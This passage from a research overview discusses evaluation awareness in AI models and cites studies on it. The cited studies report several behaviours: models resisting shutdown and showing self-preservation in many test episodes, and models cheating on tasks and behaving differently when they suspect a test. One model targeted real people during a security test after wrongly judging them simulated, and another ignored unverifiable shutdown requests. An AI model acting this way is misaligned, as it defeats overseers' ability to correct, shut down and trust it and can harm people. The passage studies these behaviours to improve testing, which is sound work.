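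Testers could correct for models' suspicion that they are being tested if they knew how it changes behaviour, but its effect varies. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have resisted partly because it mistook the shutdown notice for a puzzle, so suspicion may have made it look worse than it was. In SurvAIval, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 27B called nearly every episode a probable test in their written reasoning, yet still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of episodes. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the self-preservation rate only from 68% to 60%. Zhang, Li and colleagues concluded that suspicion was probably not the main cause of the behaviour they saw.

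The effect can also change between versions of a model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task in which models tend to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate of cheating fell only from 57% to 53%, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. This was a few days' work on cheating in one environment, and peralice calls it tentative, but it suggests that a correction worked out for one model could be badly wrong for its successor.

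Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that awareness of a test had affected a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that the company said little about how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

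Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which a model targeted real people during a security test. In their reconstructions, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence whatever the model believes about its situation. Good behaviour deserves less trust, because a model may behave well only for the test.

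More realistic tests would help. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The tests built from developers' conversations scored 0.79 on average, about the same as transcripts of real use, which scored 0.81. Those built from benchmarks scored about 0.95 and 0.98. The models under test may notice different clues than the judges did.

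Even if no model could tell that it was being tested, a test would measure only how often a model fails in the situations the test covers. On Terminal-Bench 2, Fable 5 ignored 0.0% of genuine shutdown requests when it could check their signatures and 23% when it could not.
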